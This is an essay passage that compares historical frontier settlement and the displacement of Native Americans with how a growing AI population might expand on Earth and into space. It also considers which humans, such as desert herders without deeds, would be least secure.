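Native Americans already lived on the frontier land that raised wages in Massachusetts, and Congress later used the Dawes Act to break up much of the land they had left. On April 22, 1889, about 50,000 people raced to claim two million acres that the government had obtained from the Creek and Seminole nations in what is now Oklahoma. Malthus also recognized this harm from emigration, writing that the peoples the Spanish destroyed in Mexico and Peru were morally superior to their destroyers.

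Unlike earlier frontiers, the Moon and the asteroids are uninhabited, as far as anyone knows, so an AI population could expand there without displacing anyone. But AI populations start out on Earth, and their first several doublings would happen here, where people already live.

Settlers also sometimes skipped nearer land at first. After prospectors found gold in California in 1848, hundreds of thousands of people crossed the plains or sailed around them to reach it. California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 in about 25 years. The peoples of the plains kept most of their land for longer, until railways made it worth farming. If AI operators went straight to the asteroids for metal, humans might get a similar reprieve, but it would end when someone found a profitable use for the land the operators had skipped.

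Most humans will be in a position much closer to the landlords' than to the tribes' as long as humans control the legislatures and governments enforce their land titles. Herders in many deserts are less secure. They hold their grazing land by custom, with no deed that a court would enforce, and solar panels produce the most power in deserts.
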